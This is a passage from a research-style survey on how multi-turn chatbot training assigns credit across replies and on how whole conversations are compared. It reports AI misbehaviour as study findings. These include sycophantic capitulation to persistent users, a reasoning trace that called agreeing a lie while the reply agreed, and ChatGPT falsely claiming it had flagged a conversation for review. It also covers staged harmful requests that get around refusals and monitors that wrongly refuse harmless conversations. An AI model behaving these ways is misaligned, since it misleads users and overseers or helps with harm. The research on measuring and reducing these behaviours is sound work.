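Having workers choose between replies at every turn was the best way to detect the model without conversational fine-tuning, whose replies often made little sense in context. Asked which model sounded more human, workers picked the full model 93% of the time with this method, but only 54% of the time when comparing finished conversations. Smith and colleagues suggest that nonsense is obvious during a conversation and easier to miss when reading two transcripts later. Choosing at every turn did no better than chance at distinguishing models of different sizes. Ratings at the end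 of a conversation did best there, though not by much. Under both methods that showed one model at a time, workers largely missed the difference in reply length, which is obvious when two models' replies are side by side.

The percentages for single replies exclude opening replies and count which model won more turns in each conversation, which exaggerates a consistent lead. Counting individual choices instead lowers the 93% for preference to 82%. Smith and colleagues assumed that the full model was better, so they took a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. That assumption is doubtful for reply length, since some workers chose the shorter replies and praised them as simple and direct.

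Finch and colleagues got a result more favourable to rating single replies. With 32 conversations per chatbot, scores for the overall quality of each reply separated four of the six pairs of chatbots at the 5% significance level. Ratings of whole conversations and comparisons between conversations each separated only one pair. But scoring every reply took seven times as long as rating the conversation, and fifteen scores from one conversation are not independent of each other. Finch and colleagues still think rating the whole conversation may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and they recommend labelling single replies to find specific weaknesses.

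Those labels can be noisy. In *What is wrong with you?* (2022), three workers rated each reply in 119 conversations as disliked, somewhat liked or liked. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A user's final rating may already overweight the last few replies before any training method divides it among the turns. When Smith and colleagues used workers' scores for each reply to predict their final ratings, later replies generally carried more weight. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) also reports a larger effect for later turns. In that study, the average score of the replies tracked the ratings that outside readers gave the whole conversation, but not the ratings of the users themselves, who could not reread it and may have forgotten parts.

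### What a preference between two replies measures

Raters can more easily tell which of two chatbots is better than which reply affected a conversation's outcome. If one model's replies are better on average at every turn, raters can notice this even if they misjudge the consequences of most individual replies. The important question for training is what raters have in mind when they prefer one reply to another.

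Knox and colleagues distinguish two possibilities in their work on learning rewards from human preferences. A rater may judge by the reward collected so far, adding up the good and bad things that have happened in the part shown. Or the rater may judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. For a single reply, regret is

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

where the star means that the assistant writes the best possible replies from then on.

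Judging by reward so far and judging by regret can give very different ratings when only the final outcome carries a reward. In the website conversation, the reply that makes the wrong assumption and a reply that asks about database versions tie on reward so far. A rater who has to choose anyway will probably go by how helpful each reply looks, which favours the confident instructions. A rater who judges by regret will prefer the question, because the best conversation that could follow it is likely to go better.

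Regret is still not quite the credit defined earlier, because it assumes ideal later replies. Suppose more generally that the rater imagines some policy $\mu$ writing the rest of the assistant's side, and prefers $a$ to $a'$ with probability

$$P(a \succ a' \mid s) = \sigma\Big(\kappa\big[Q^\mu(s,a) - Q^\mu(s,a')\big]\Big)$$

where $\kappa$ says how reliably the rater picks the reply with the higher value. If $\mu$ matches the assistant's actual policy $\pi$, and the rater is also right about how users respond, the difference in brackets is exactly the credit $C(a,a' \mid s,\pi)$. Turn-level labels are then sufficient. A reward model fitted to them recovers the credit up to the scale $\kappa$, and making the better replies more probable at every turn improves the expected outcome of the whole conversation.

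If $\mu$ is wrong, the labels can favor the worse reply. In the earlier example, the assistant made poor use of the answers to its clarifying question, but a rater who imagines a competent assistant would still prefer that it ask.

Shani and colleagues argue that raters cannot be expected to meet the condition, because they see neither the user's next message nor the chatbot's response to it. They give the example of a seller who opens with a price that is too high. The price looks like a mistake on its own, but it may be part of a strategy that leads to a higher sale price. They think collecting preferences between such intermediate steps could introduce "destructive biases".

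They tested the idea with a model that played a teacher and a simulated student whose preferred way of learning the teacher did not know. They trained three versions of the teacher with a similar reward-model approach. For the first, a language-model judge chose between two replies at the same turn, with instructions to consider their effect on the whole conversation. For the second, they continued the conversation from both replies and had the judge compare the finished versions. For the third, they used comparisons between whole conversations from start to finish. The teacher trained on whole conversations beat the first version in 60.1% of comparisons and the second in 59.2%.

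This supports whole-conversation feedback, but only partly for the reason given. If the main problem were that the judge couldn't see where each reply would lead, continuing the conversation from both replies should have helped. Yet the teacher trained that way won only 48.5% of comparisons with the teacher trained on choices between the replies alone. Shani and colleagues suggest that labels based on continuations go out of date because training changes the policy that produced the continuations, and that these labels compare only replies on the same conversational path.

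Labels on single replies also helped. The teacher trained on them beat the model it started from 83.6% of the time, slightly more often than the teacher trained on whole conversations (78.8%). The gap between the two was much wider for a larger model with a stronger judge, where whole-conversation training won 82% of the direct comparisons. Since language models gave all the labels, the experiment provides little evidence about how well people anticipate the rest of a conversation.

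### Showing the rater what happens next

Developers can also let raters see what a reply leads to, so they don't have to predict it. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi propose that annotators answer each candidate clarifying question, read the model's next reply, and then choose the candidate that served them best. Several annotators do this for each request, because they may mean different things by it. The candidate that satisfies the most annotators is preferred, and a tie goes to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

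Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the scheme with simulated users. They took factual questions from Google searches, each with one or more answers already recorded by human annotators, and created a user for each answer. A question about "football", for instance, may refer to either of two sports. Each simulated user replied to the clarifying question in line with its assigned answer, and a model then tried to give that answer. Clarifying questions that led more users to their assigned answers ranked higher.

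The table shows how well the final answers matched the ones users expected. The score is F1, which penalises both wrong and missing answers and has a maximum of 100. All the models in the table always ask a question first.

| Base model | Imitation of example questions only | Plus a reward model trained on single-turn preferences | Plus labels from simulated next turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
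| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The labels based on simulated turns did best throughout, but they had other advantages besides foresight. They came from the same kind of factual questions as the test and used the correct answers, while the single-turn reward model was trained on 3.8 million general preferences and had no access to those answers. A fairer comparison would give the single-turn judge the list of possible answers and withhold only the next two messages.

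The labels also depend on which model writes the next reply. In the main experiment, a separate model trained to answer after clarifications wrote that reply. When Zhang, Knox and Choi merged the two models into one, the score fell from 32.8 to 28.7 for Llama 2 and from 36.5 to 34.6 for Llama 3. Their method looks only one exchange ahead, so it would detect a useless question but probably not the wrong database assumption, which causes no visible problems until several turns later.

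### Whether a judge should see the history

Raters often have to judge a reply without seeing what follows it, and some researchers also deliberately hide what came before. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases in which chatbots had contributed to serious psychological harm, and ran them with four models. A language-model judge then labelled each reply as improving, worsening or not changing the user's situation. The judge saw the user's latest message, the reply and a description of the scenario, but none of the earlier conversation, because the researchers were concerned that earlier replies would influence its rating of the current one.

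The concern is reasonable, because a judge that has seen the assistant make the wrong database assumption may well mark down its later advice about a backup. But the scenario description creates a similar problem, because it included the harmful pattern and the expected outcome, and the judge read it before any of the replies.

A judge that can't see the earlier conversation can at best estimate how well a reply would do on average across all the conversations in which the user might have sent the same message. For example, if someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether the front door is really locked, reassurance may be kind the first time but feed the compulsion the eighth time, even if the two exchanges are identical.

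*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, February 2026) simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with various psychiatric vulnerabilities. One judge rated each reply after seeing only that reply and the user's latest message, and another rated whole conversations. The average of a conversation's turn scores correlated with its overall score at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. On its own, this result suggests that the choice between rating single replies and rating whole conversations matters little.

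That correlation doesn't show whether the judge blamed the right replies. Randomly shuffling the turn scores within each conversation would leave every average the same, and therefore the 0.87 too, but the scores would no longer show which reply was at fault. In the website conversation, a judge who gave the assumption a good score and the apology a bad one would produce the same average as a judge who did the reverse.

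Averaging also hides random error. Suppose that each turn score is the conversation's overall severity plus an independent error whose variance is $\sigma^2$ times that of the severity. The average of $T$ scores then correlates with the severity at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/T}}$$

If a single score has a correlation of only 0.49, $\sigma^2$ is about 3.2. With eight turns, the median length in the audit, the correlation of the average rises to 0.85. The chatbots in the audit also differed greatly in how often they behaved badly, so a judge could achieve much of the accuracy on whole conversations by recognising a bad chatbot, without knowing which of its replies were bad. If a few key turns dominate a user's experience, as *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) suggests they may, an average that counts all turns equally is a poor measure of those turns.

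Weilnhammer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the judge's scores and those of 27 doctors who rated single exchanges. Two doctors who rated the same exchange agreed less, at 0.41, so the judge was about as reliable as another doctor. But like the judge, the doctors saw no conversation history, so their ratings test how well the judge assesses an isolated exchange and cannot show what it missed without that history.

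In a follow-up experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues gave their judge the full preceding conversation but told it to score only the last message. In each conversation, they took the first reply that had scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, replaced it with a safer version, and let the same chatbot and simulated user continue from both versions. Across about 500 conversations, the chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the replacement. Over the next five replies, which the judge again scored without the history, the difference averaged about 0.4 points.

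So the replies the judge flagged influenced what came after them, which the correlation of 0.87 could not have shown. But the experiment did not replace replies the judge had rated harmless, and those would include a reply like the wrong database assumption.

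## Failures that develop over several turns

The wrong database assumption is only one kind of delayed failure, and other kinds need different feedback.

A late mistake is a bad reply that comes after good ones. Suppose the assistant tells the user six times to make a backup and then, after the user's seventh complaint, agrees that backups are a waste of time. A rater can mark that reply down without knowing what happens next, so a turn-level label is enough. Most of the blame belongs to that reply, and earlier replies share the blame only if they made the mistake more likely.

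An early mistake, like the database assumption, causes problems in later turns. The second reply caused most of the failure here, but a rating of the whole conversation shows only that it went badly, not which reply was responsible. Labeling the second reply helps only if the rater can see or predict the later turns.

In a gradual failure, every reply looks acceptable on its own. An assistant might praise a business plan a little more at each turn until the user quits their job to pursue it. A rater has to see the whole conversation to notice the failure, and many replies jointly cause it, which is the problem Shapley values address. If the assistant flatters nearly everyone like this, each reply also has an advantage close to zero, because the value before the reply already accounts for the flattery to come.

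Small steps are hard to label even when the rater knows what to look for. Suppose ten flattering replies each raise the probability of a bad outcome by 5 percentage points compared with a more restrained reply, so that together they do as much damage as one mistake that raises it by 50. A rater who follows the preference formula from the previous section and picks the better reply 88% of the time when the two differ by 50 points would pick it only 55% of the time when they differ by 5. It would take nearly 400 judgements of the closer pair to distinguish that preference from chance, compared with about seven for the other. A reward model can pool evidence from many similar pairs, but even a slight liking for praise among raters could reverse the label.

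### Giving in to a persistent user

Capitulation means giving up a correct or safe position because the user persists without offering a new reason. It is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a sycophancy test with 500 prompts of five turns each. Some prompts require the model to defend a position in a debate, while others rest on a false assumption or a stereotype. The user keeps pushing back, and a judge model labels whether each reply still holds the original position. The turn of flip is the number of replies that hold the position before the first one that doesn't, and the number of flips is how many times the model changes sides. A model that gives in at the third turn, recovers at the fourth and gives in again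 at the fifth has a turn of flip of 2 and three flips.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts these measures for training. At every turn, the model must choose an answer from a fixed set, such as true or false, because an automatic reward can't score open-ended replies.

Five turns may be too few to reveal these failures. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tested models in conversations of up to 25 turns with a simulated user who is sure of something false and never changes their mind. Each model received 100 opening questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype. The simulated user answered every reply with a new one-sentence argument, choosing from 23 kinds of fallacy and plain disagreement. A judge model scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A score of 0, called a collapse, meant that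 the model had stated the false belief as its own, without conditions, and it ended the conversation.

The table gives the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by each turn.

| Model | Question assumes | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | False fact | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | False fact | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
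| Claude Sonnet 5 | False fact | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | False fact | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stereotype | 41 | 54 | 57 | 60 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Stereotype | 30 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stereotype | 9 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Stereotype | 0 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 20 |

The figures for false facts include two to eight conversations per model in which the first reply did not state the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which may have biased its results.

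A five-turn test would miss many of these failures. But the percentages don't show that long conversations wear a model down, because a collapse is final and so the percentages can only rise with length. The risk of collapse in conversations that haven't yet collapsed is more informative. Of the 58 conversations about false facts in which Claude Sonnet 5 had not collapsed by turn 5, 20 collapsed by turn 10. Of the 30 that had lasted through turn 15, two collapsed by turn 20. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the corresponding figures are 20 of 75 and 5 of 47. This falling risk is what one would expect if a model gives in more easily on some questions than on others. Long conversations could still wear a model down, but the effect could be hidden because the questions that remain at turn 15 are the ones the model defends best.

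Tang and colleagues also found that drops in the judge's score did not reliably predict a later collapse, which suggests that many collapses are late mistakes rather than the end of a gradual retreat. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, still fully held that position at turn 9, and gave in at turn 12 after a direct challenge. Its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out a reply, described agreeing as a lie and contained a planned correction that was missing from the reply.

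Among models with readable traces, the correct position still appeared in the trace in 50% to 89% of the collapses examined, depending on the model and the type of question. This is not surprising, because the model had usually stated that position earlier in the conversation, but it makes forgetting an unlikely explanation for the collapse.

A turn-level label is enough to detect such failures. The judge in this experiment saw only the current exchange, the false belief and the correct position, and it agreed with a human annotator on 88% of 100 sampled turns. Developers need training data that contains long arguments, so that there are late replies to label. They also need raters who look for more than explicit endorsement of a falsehood. One reply told a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them, but it did not count as a collapse because it didn't state the stereotype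 as a general truth.

The user's behaviour also matters. With SYCON Bench's fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false facts by turn 5, compared with 50% when the simulated user responded to the model's replies. The score dropped on 44.3% of the turns in which the user made an emotional appeal, compared with 20% to 26% for the other types of argument. But the simulated user chose its arguments based on the conversation, so it may have made emotional appeals when the model was already easier to persuade.

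### When changing position is right

The user in Tang and colleagues' test is always wrong, so every collapse is a mistake. Real users are often right, so counting every change of position against the assistant would penalize it for accepting correct objections. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, give the example of a team leader who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant should keep saying that nobody has shown intent if the leader only insists, but it should change its view if the leader produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it.

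To test how SYCON Bench's measures handle this, Pulipaka and colleagues ran 55 scenarios in which the user brings valid new evidence partway through. They judged each later reply separately using SYCON's instructions and compared the results with those of their own judge, which reads the whole conversation. SYCON's method recorded a flip in 25 conversations, but the whole-conversation judge passed 14 of these as correct updates. It also failed 9 of the 30 conversations without a flip, because the assistant had steadily accommodated the user without changing sides. In the deadline example, an assistant could do that by saying a complaint alleging deliberate sabotage "looks good" and burying its objection among minor edits.

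Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that they applied SYCON's method to scenarios it was not built for. The comparison also treats their own judge as the standard. On a validation set, that judge's agreement with human labels was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.60 between pairs of humans. On a separate test set, the judge's agreement fell to 0.63. Still, the basic objection is sound for both training and testing, because a label on one reply, without the history, can't distinguish a warranted change of mind from capitulation.

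The full benchmark has 500 scenarios, each with five user messages and five replies. Without special instructions, eight models showed sycophancy in 26.2% to 64.4% of the scenarios meant to test for it. For each failure, the judge quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly. The first reply contained 6% of these sentences, the second 17%, the third 20%, the fourth 26% and the fifth 31%.

Although 94% of the failures came after the first reply, an even spread over five replies would put 80% there. The scenarios also add pressure as they go, and an assistant can't give in to pressure before the user applies any. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the clearest failure is not always the first one, so the failure may have begun before the quoted reply. A training method that blamed only the quoted reply could miss the one where the failure began.

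Efforts to discourage yielding can also be too broad. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But its failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% in scenarios that tested whether it responded properly to what users said about their feelings and circumstances. With instructions that also asked for warmth, its sycophancy rate was 24.9% and its failure rate in those scenarios was 0.9%. Labels that treat every sympathetic remark as a concession could have the same side effect as the accuracy instructions.

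### Where the tendency to yield comes from

If training on feedback makes assistants give in, the way that training assigns credit may be part of the cause. Two studies compared versions of the same model from different stages of training to find where the behaviour comes from, and they reached different conclusions.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families in October 2026. The stages ran from base models, which have only learned to predict text, through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to the released assistants. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and Yao and colleagues measured how firmly a model held an answer separately from how much a suggestion moved it. Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the one the user suggests. With $p_0$ for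 the model's probabilities before the suggestion and $p_s$ for those after it,

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}$$

The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If it gives its own answer 90% and $x$ 5%, the gap is about 2.9, so a push of 3 is enough. If it gives them 99% and 0.5%, the gap is about 5.3, and the same push is too small. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore just be more certain, and it would keep its wrong answers too.

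Post-training, the stages after text prediction, greatly increased the gaps. This often made the models less likely to switch answers within a single prompt. But when the user replied to a correct answer in a second turn with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", every post-trained version gave up its answer more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Even on the fifth of questions they answered with the most certainty, the released assistants gave up between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

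Naming an alternative had a larger effect. When the sentence "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option came before the question, post-trained models chose that option on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When the same sentence came after the model had answered, the range was 61% to 100%. Most post-trained models switched from firmly held answers nearly as often as from loosely held ones. But Qwen2.5 Instruct switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so post-training does not inevitably make models yield this often.

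Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that models usually begin yielding to user disagreement before post-training. They tested 741 checkpoints (versions saved during training) from 30 models. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and wrote its first verdict themselves. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and they measured how much more often the checkpoint changed the verdict after disagreement. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 when the developers added data containing instructions, well before post-training. Across 29 models, post-training typically raised or lowered the difference by about 0.11.

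The two studies measure slightly different things. Yao and colleagues looked at correct answers the model had chosen itself, whereas Huang and Cai planted both possible verdicts, including ones the model might have rejected. Models probably abandon a planted verdict more readily. At the end of its first stage of training, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time even after a neutral remark.

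Huang and Cai found that post-training largely determines which questions a model yields on. In predicting those questions for the released version of Tülu-3 8B, the model's own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for a model that someone else had trained from the same base. So two assistants with similar average scores can yield on different questions, depending partly on the feedback their developers used. Neither study compared feedback on single replies with feedback on whole conversations, so they don't show whether better credit assignment would have prevented the yielding. Yao and colleagues mostly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their conversations stopped at the second turn.

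### Assumptions made too early

Some failures begin before the user has had a chance to disagree with anything. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared simulated conversations in which users gave their instructions over several turns with single prompts that gave everything at once. Across six kinds of task, 15 models performed 39% worse on average in the conversations. The models often made assumptions in early turns, attempted a full solution too soon and then relied on it too heavily. They did not recover after making these mistakes.

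Most of the loss was in reliability, which Laban and colleagues measure by the gap between a model's best and worst conversations. The best conversations got somewhat worse, but the gap grew much larger. This fits the idea that a conversation's outcome depends on whether the model's early guesses happen to be right.

The comparison between the two formats shows that spreading out the instructions lowers performance, but not how much of the loss comes from the early guesses. Later turns might go badly for other reasons, such as difficulty combining details from several messages. Measuring the effect of a guess would require a replacement experiment like that of Weilnhammer and colleagues, with a clarifying question in place of the guess.

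If an assistant almost never corrects its early assumptions, a later reply that leaves one uncorrected has an advantage near zero, and the original guess gets nearly all the blame. Training on advantages could still teach the assistant to recover, because a rare reply that corrected the assumption would get a lot of credit. But such replies first have to occur in the training conversations.

### Harm spread over several requests

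A user with a harmful goal may get more help by asking in stages than by asking for everything at once. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, measured the difference on 132 harmful goals. They compared putting the whole goal in a single message with having a simulated user work towards it over several turns, following a plan that averaged about four steps. Their harm score is the percentage of conversations in which the assistant produced harmful content.

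| Model | Harm score, one message | Harm score, several turns | Harm score, several turns with a monitor | Harmless conversations wrongly refused, without and with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 86.4% | 9.9% | 8.9% and 11.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8% | 42.4% | 0.8% | 21.2% and 21.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 14.4% | 0.8% | 12.3% and 15.1% |

The difference is large enough to matter, but not all of these failures developed gradually. A conversation counted as harmful only if the assistant produced a reply that an automatic classifier labelled harmful, so in many cases a turn-level label might have caught it. Longer conversations also give the assistant more chances to produce such a reply. The scores don't measure how often every reply passed the classifier but the combination was still dangerous.

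Guo and colleagues also tested existing safety classifiers that could read the whole conversation and warn the assistant at each turn. These lowered Llama 3.1 8B's harm score to between 30% and 61%. The one that lowered it most also made the assistant refuse 55% of the harmless conversations, so access to the history is not enough to judge where a conversation is heading.

Their own monitor, TrajSafe, did much better, as the table shows. It is a small language model that reads each user message before the assistant replies. It can do nothing, or it can advise the assistant to ask about the user's purpose, limit the answer, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. During training, it tried several pieces of advice at the same point, the conversation continued from each, and each resulting conversation received the reward

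$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h) + \tfrac{1}{2}s$$

Here $h$ is a harm score between 0 and 1 for the conversation, and $s$ rewards restraint. In a harmless conversation, $s$ is 1 if the monitor never intervenes and less than 0.3 otherwise. In a harmful conversation, $s$ is 0 if the monitor never intervenes, 1 if it intervenes once or twice, and 0.3 lower for each additional intervention.

Training the monitor without branching, which means trying alternative actions at the same point in a conversation, left Llama 3.1 8B with a harm score of 20.5%, about twice as high as with branching. Both versions learned from a score for the whole conversation, but branching let the monitor compare the results of different actions taken after the same history. This is evidence about how to train a monitor, but Guo and colleagues kept the assistant fixed, so they did not work out which of its replies deserved blame.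 The malicious users were also simulated, and real ones could adapt once they knew about the monitor.

### Drift in ordinary conversations

Most users are not trying to obtain anything harmful or win an argument, but an assistant can still develop bad habits over a conversation with them. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a code of conduct for such conversations. Under this code, an assistant should not, among other things, pretend to have human experiences, flatter users without being asked, present itself as a replacement for human relationships or use tricks to keep the conversation going.

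Huang and colleagues then searched a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the first reply followed the code but a later one broke it. They found 229, each two to five turns long, so a first reply that follows the code doesn't guarantee that later ones will. Because they selected conversations that contained a later violation, the count doesn't measure how common such violations are.

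To test newer models, Huang and colleagues gave each model the real conversation up to each user message and had it write the next reply. Grok 4.7 did best, but it broke at least one relevant rule in 39% of the conversations, compared with 32% of the separate opening messages in the main benchmark. All 15 models tested both ways did worse on conversations by this measure. The researchers attribute part of the difference to conversations having more replies in which a model could break each rule.

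The models ranked similarly in both tests, with a correlation of 0.73, so a model's opening replies are some guide to its later ones. But some models ranked very differently. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth on opening messages to 11th on conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to 14th, mainly because both flattered users and imitated human speech more often in conversations.

In this test, every model continued a history that ChatGPT had written, and the user's next message responded to ChatGPT. A model's own earlier replies therefore couldn't cause or prevent its later mistakes. The test can detect mistakes in later turns, but it doesn't measure drift that a model causes itself.

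Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, let the tested model write all of its own replies. Ten models held a total of 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, and a judge model then decided whether a particular helpful or harmful behaviour had occurred. The models avoided the harmful behaviours in 53.1% of evaluations. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed.

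Archiwaranguprok and colleagues distinguish behaviours that become worrying only through repetition, such as encouraging a user to depend on the assistant, from those that appear only after several turns. If a behaviour first appears in the fifth reply, assigning blame can at least start with that reply, but a harmful pattern of repetition isn't contained in any single reply. The 53.1% figure combines both kinds with harms that can appear in a single reply, so we can't tell from it how much the later turns added.

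Real cases can last far longer than six turns. In May 2025, ChatGPT began encouraging a user named Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and it continued for nearly a month. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, which contain more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

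Brooks eventually realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and later said it had submitted several critical flags. It could do neither, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. These mistakes came late in the conversation, and a rater who knew what ChatGPT could do would recognise them without reading the rest of the transcript.

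The delusion itself looks more like a gradual failure, but ChatGPT's individual replies may have looked unacceptable even at the time. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged its messages to Brooks. If so, many of the replies were recognisably bad one at a time, and turn-level labels could have been useful feedback. When Brooks described the experience to OpenAI's support staff, they encouraged him in one reply to give a thumbs-down to incorrect or problematic responses. A thumbs-down applies to a single message, so he could not have used it to report that the problem was the whole month of conversation.

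A single case cannot show how often this happens or which replies caused the outcome. Nobody knows how Brooks would have responded if ChatGPT had expressed doubt in the first week.

Huang and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and academic researchers that harmful social behaviour becomes more common as conversations grow longer. Length could be the cause, perhaps because the assistant imitates its own earlier replies. But people who are lonely, distressed or absorbed in a false belief may have longer conversations, and their messages may be harder to answer well from the start.

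An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the assistant the same late message from a long conversation after three different histories. One would be the original, another would correct the assistant's earlier lapses, and a third would leave out most of the earlier exchanges. If correcting the lapses improved the next reply, the assistant's earlier words would be part of the cause. If only shortening the history helped, length would be the likelier explanation. If neither helped, the cause would probably be the user's message or how the assistant handles such messages regardless of the conversation's length.

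## Training on comparisons between whole conversations

Feedback on a whole conversation can capture a gradual failure that no single reply reveals. The simplest way to train on this feedback is to give every reply the conversation's score.

### The same score for every reply

Suppose a developer uses GRPO and has the assistant hold eight conversations that begin with the same request. Four succeed and score 1, and four fail and score 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets $(1-0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and each failure gets $(0-0.5)/0.5 = -1$. Every reply in a conversation receives that conversation's +1 or -1.

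Training on comparisons between whole conversations makes a careless reply more probable if the conversation succeeded anyway, and good advice, such as advice to make a backup, less probable if the conversation failed. *TRACE* (2026) describes five failed runs in which a model had searched for and gathered enough information to answer a question, then lost the answer after one more step. This training penalizes the searches that found the answer as much as the step that lost it.

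These errors cancel over many conversations. In the earlier clarifying-question example, half of all conversations succeed, as in the group of eight. With that baseline, a question gets $+1$ in the 80% of its conversations that succeed and $-1$ in the other 20%, which averages $+0.6$. An immediate answer succeeds 40% of the time, so it averages $-0.2$. These averages are twice the advantages of $+0.3$ and $-0.1$ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 here.

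The same holds for any reply when the only reward $R$ comes at the end and $\gamma = 1$. Pan and Schölkopf's split of the return into skill and luck shows why. The terms from before turn $t$ depend only on the transcript so far, and the terms from after the reply average zero. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R - V^\pi(s_1) \mid s_t, a_t\big] = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) + \big[V^\pi(s_t) - V^\pi(s_1)\big]$$

The last bracket measures how well the conversation was already going and is the same whichever reply the assistant gives next. It doesn't affect the average update, because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so training cannot make them all more probable at once. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use this fact to show that subtracting a baseline adds no bias.

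In any one conversation, the score mixes a reply's own effect with the state the conversation had already reached and with later chance events. *RTPO* (2026) rejects the score as a signal for single turns for this reason, but the earlier state and later chance don't change the average update. Mishra and colleagues also argue that GRPO becomes biased when some rewards arrive midway, because it credits a reply with rewards from before it. Those rewards do distort the estimate of the reply's advantage, but they are the same whichever reply comes next, so the average update is still right.

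GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the outcomes and by the length of the conversation. With pass-or-fail outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each request counts, but not the direction of its average update. Dividing by length causes a bias. The standard objective, which *PBSD* (2026) sets out for models that act over several turns, averages over all the tokens in a conversation, so a failure twice as long gets half the penalty per token.

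The main drawback of giving every reply the same score is noise. Suppose conversations succeed 52.5% of the time with one reply and 47.5% with another. If each success scores +1 and each failure −1, the average scores differ by only 0.1. The developer would need about 800 conversations with each reply before that difference reached twice its standard error. If the success rates were 75% and 25%, six conversations with each would be enough.

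The model learns nothing from a group in which every conversation has the same outcome, because every score equals the average and every reply gets zero credit. This happens in fewer than 1% of groups of eight if half of all conversations succeed, but in 43% if 90% succeed. If a harm occurs in 1% of conversations, about 92% of groups contain no example of it, so training on that harm alone would waste most of the conversations. Mishra and colleagues consider it an advantage that uniform groups have no effect, because training then concentrates on requests that the model only sometimes gets right. For rare harms, though, developers need to find requests that provoke them more often.

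### From scores to preferences

GRPO requires a score for each conversation, but people are better at comparing things than at scoring them. Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), which Shani and colleagues introduced in 2024, requires only a judgement of which of two finished conversations is better. Both conversations start from the same request, and the rater compares the complete transcripts. MTPO doesn't use preferences between intermediate replies because Shani and colleagues distrust them.

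MTPO also drops the Bradley-Terry assumption that every conversation has a hidden score. Suppose a third of raters rank three assistants in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

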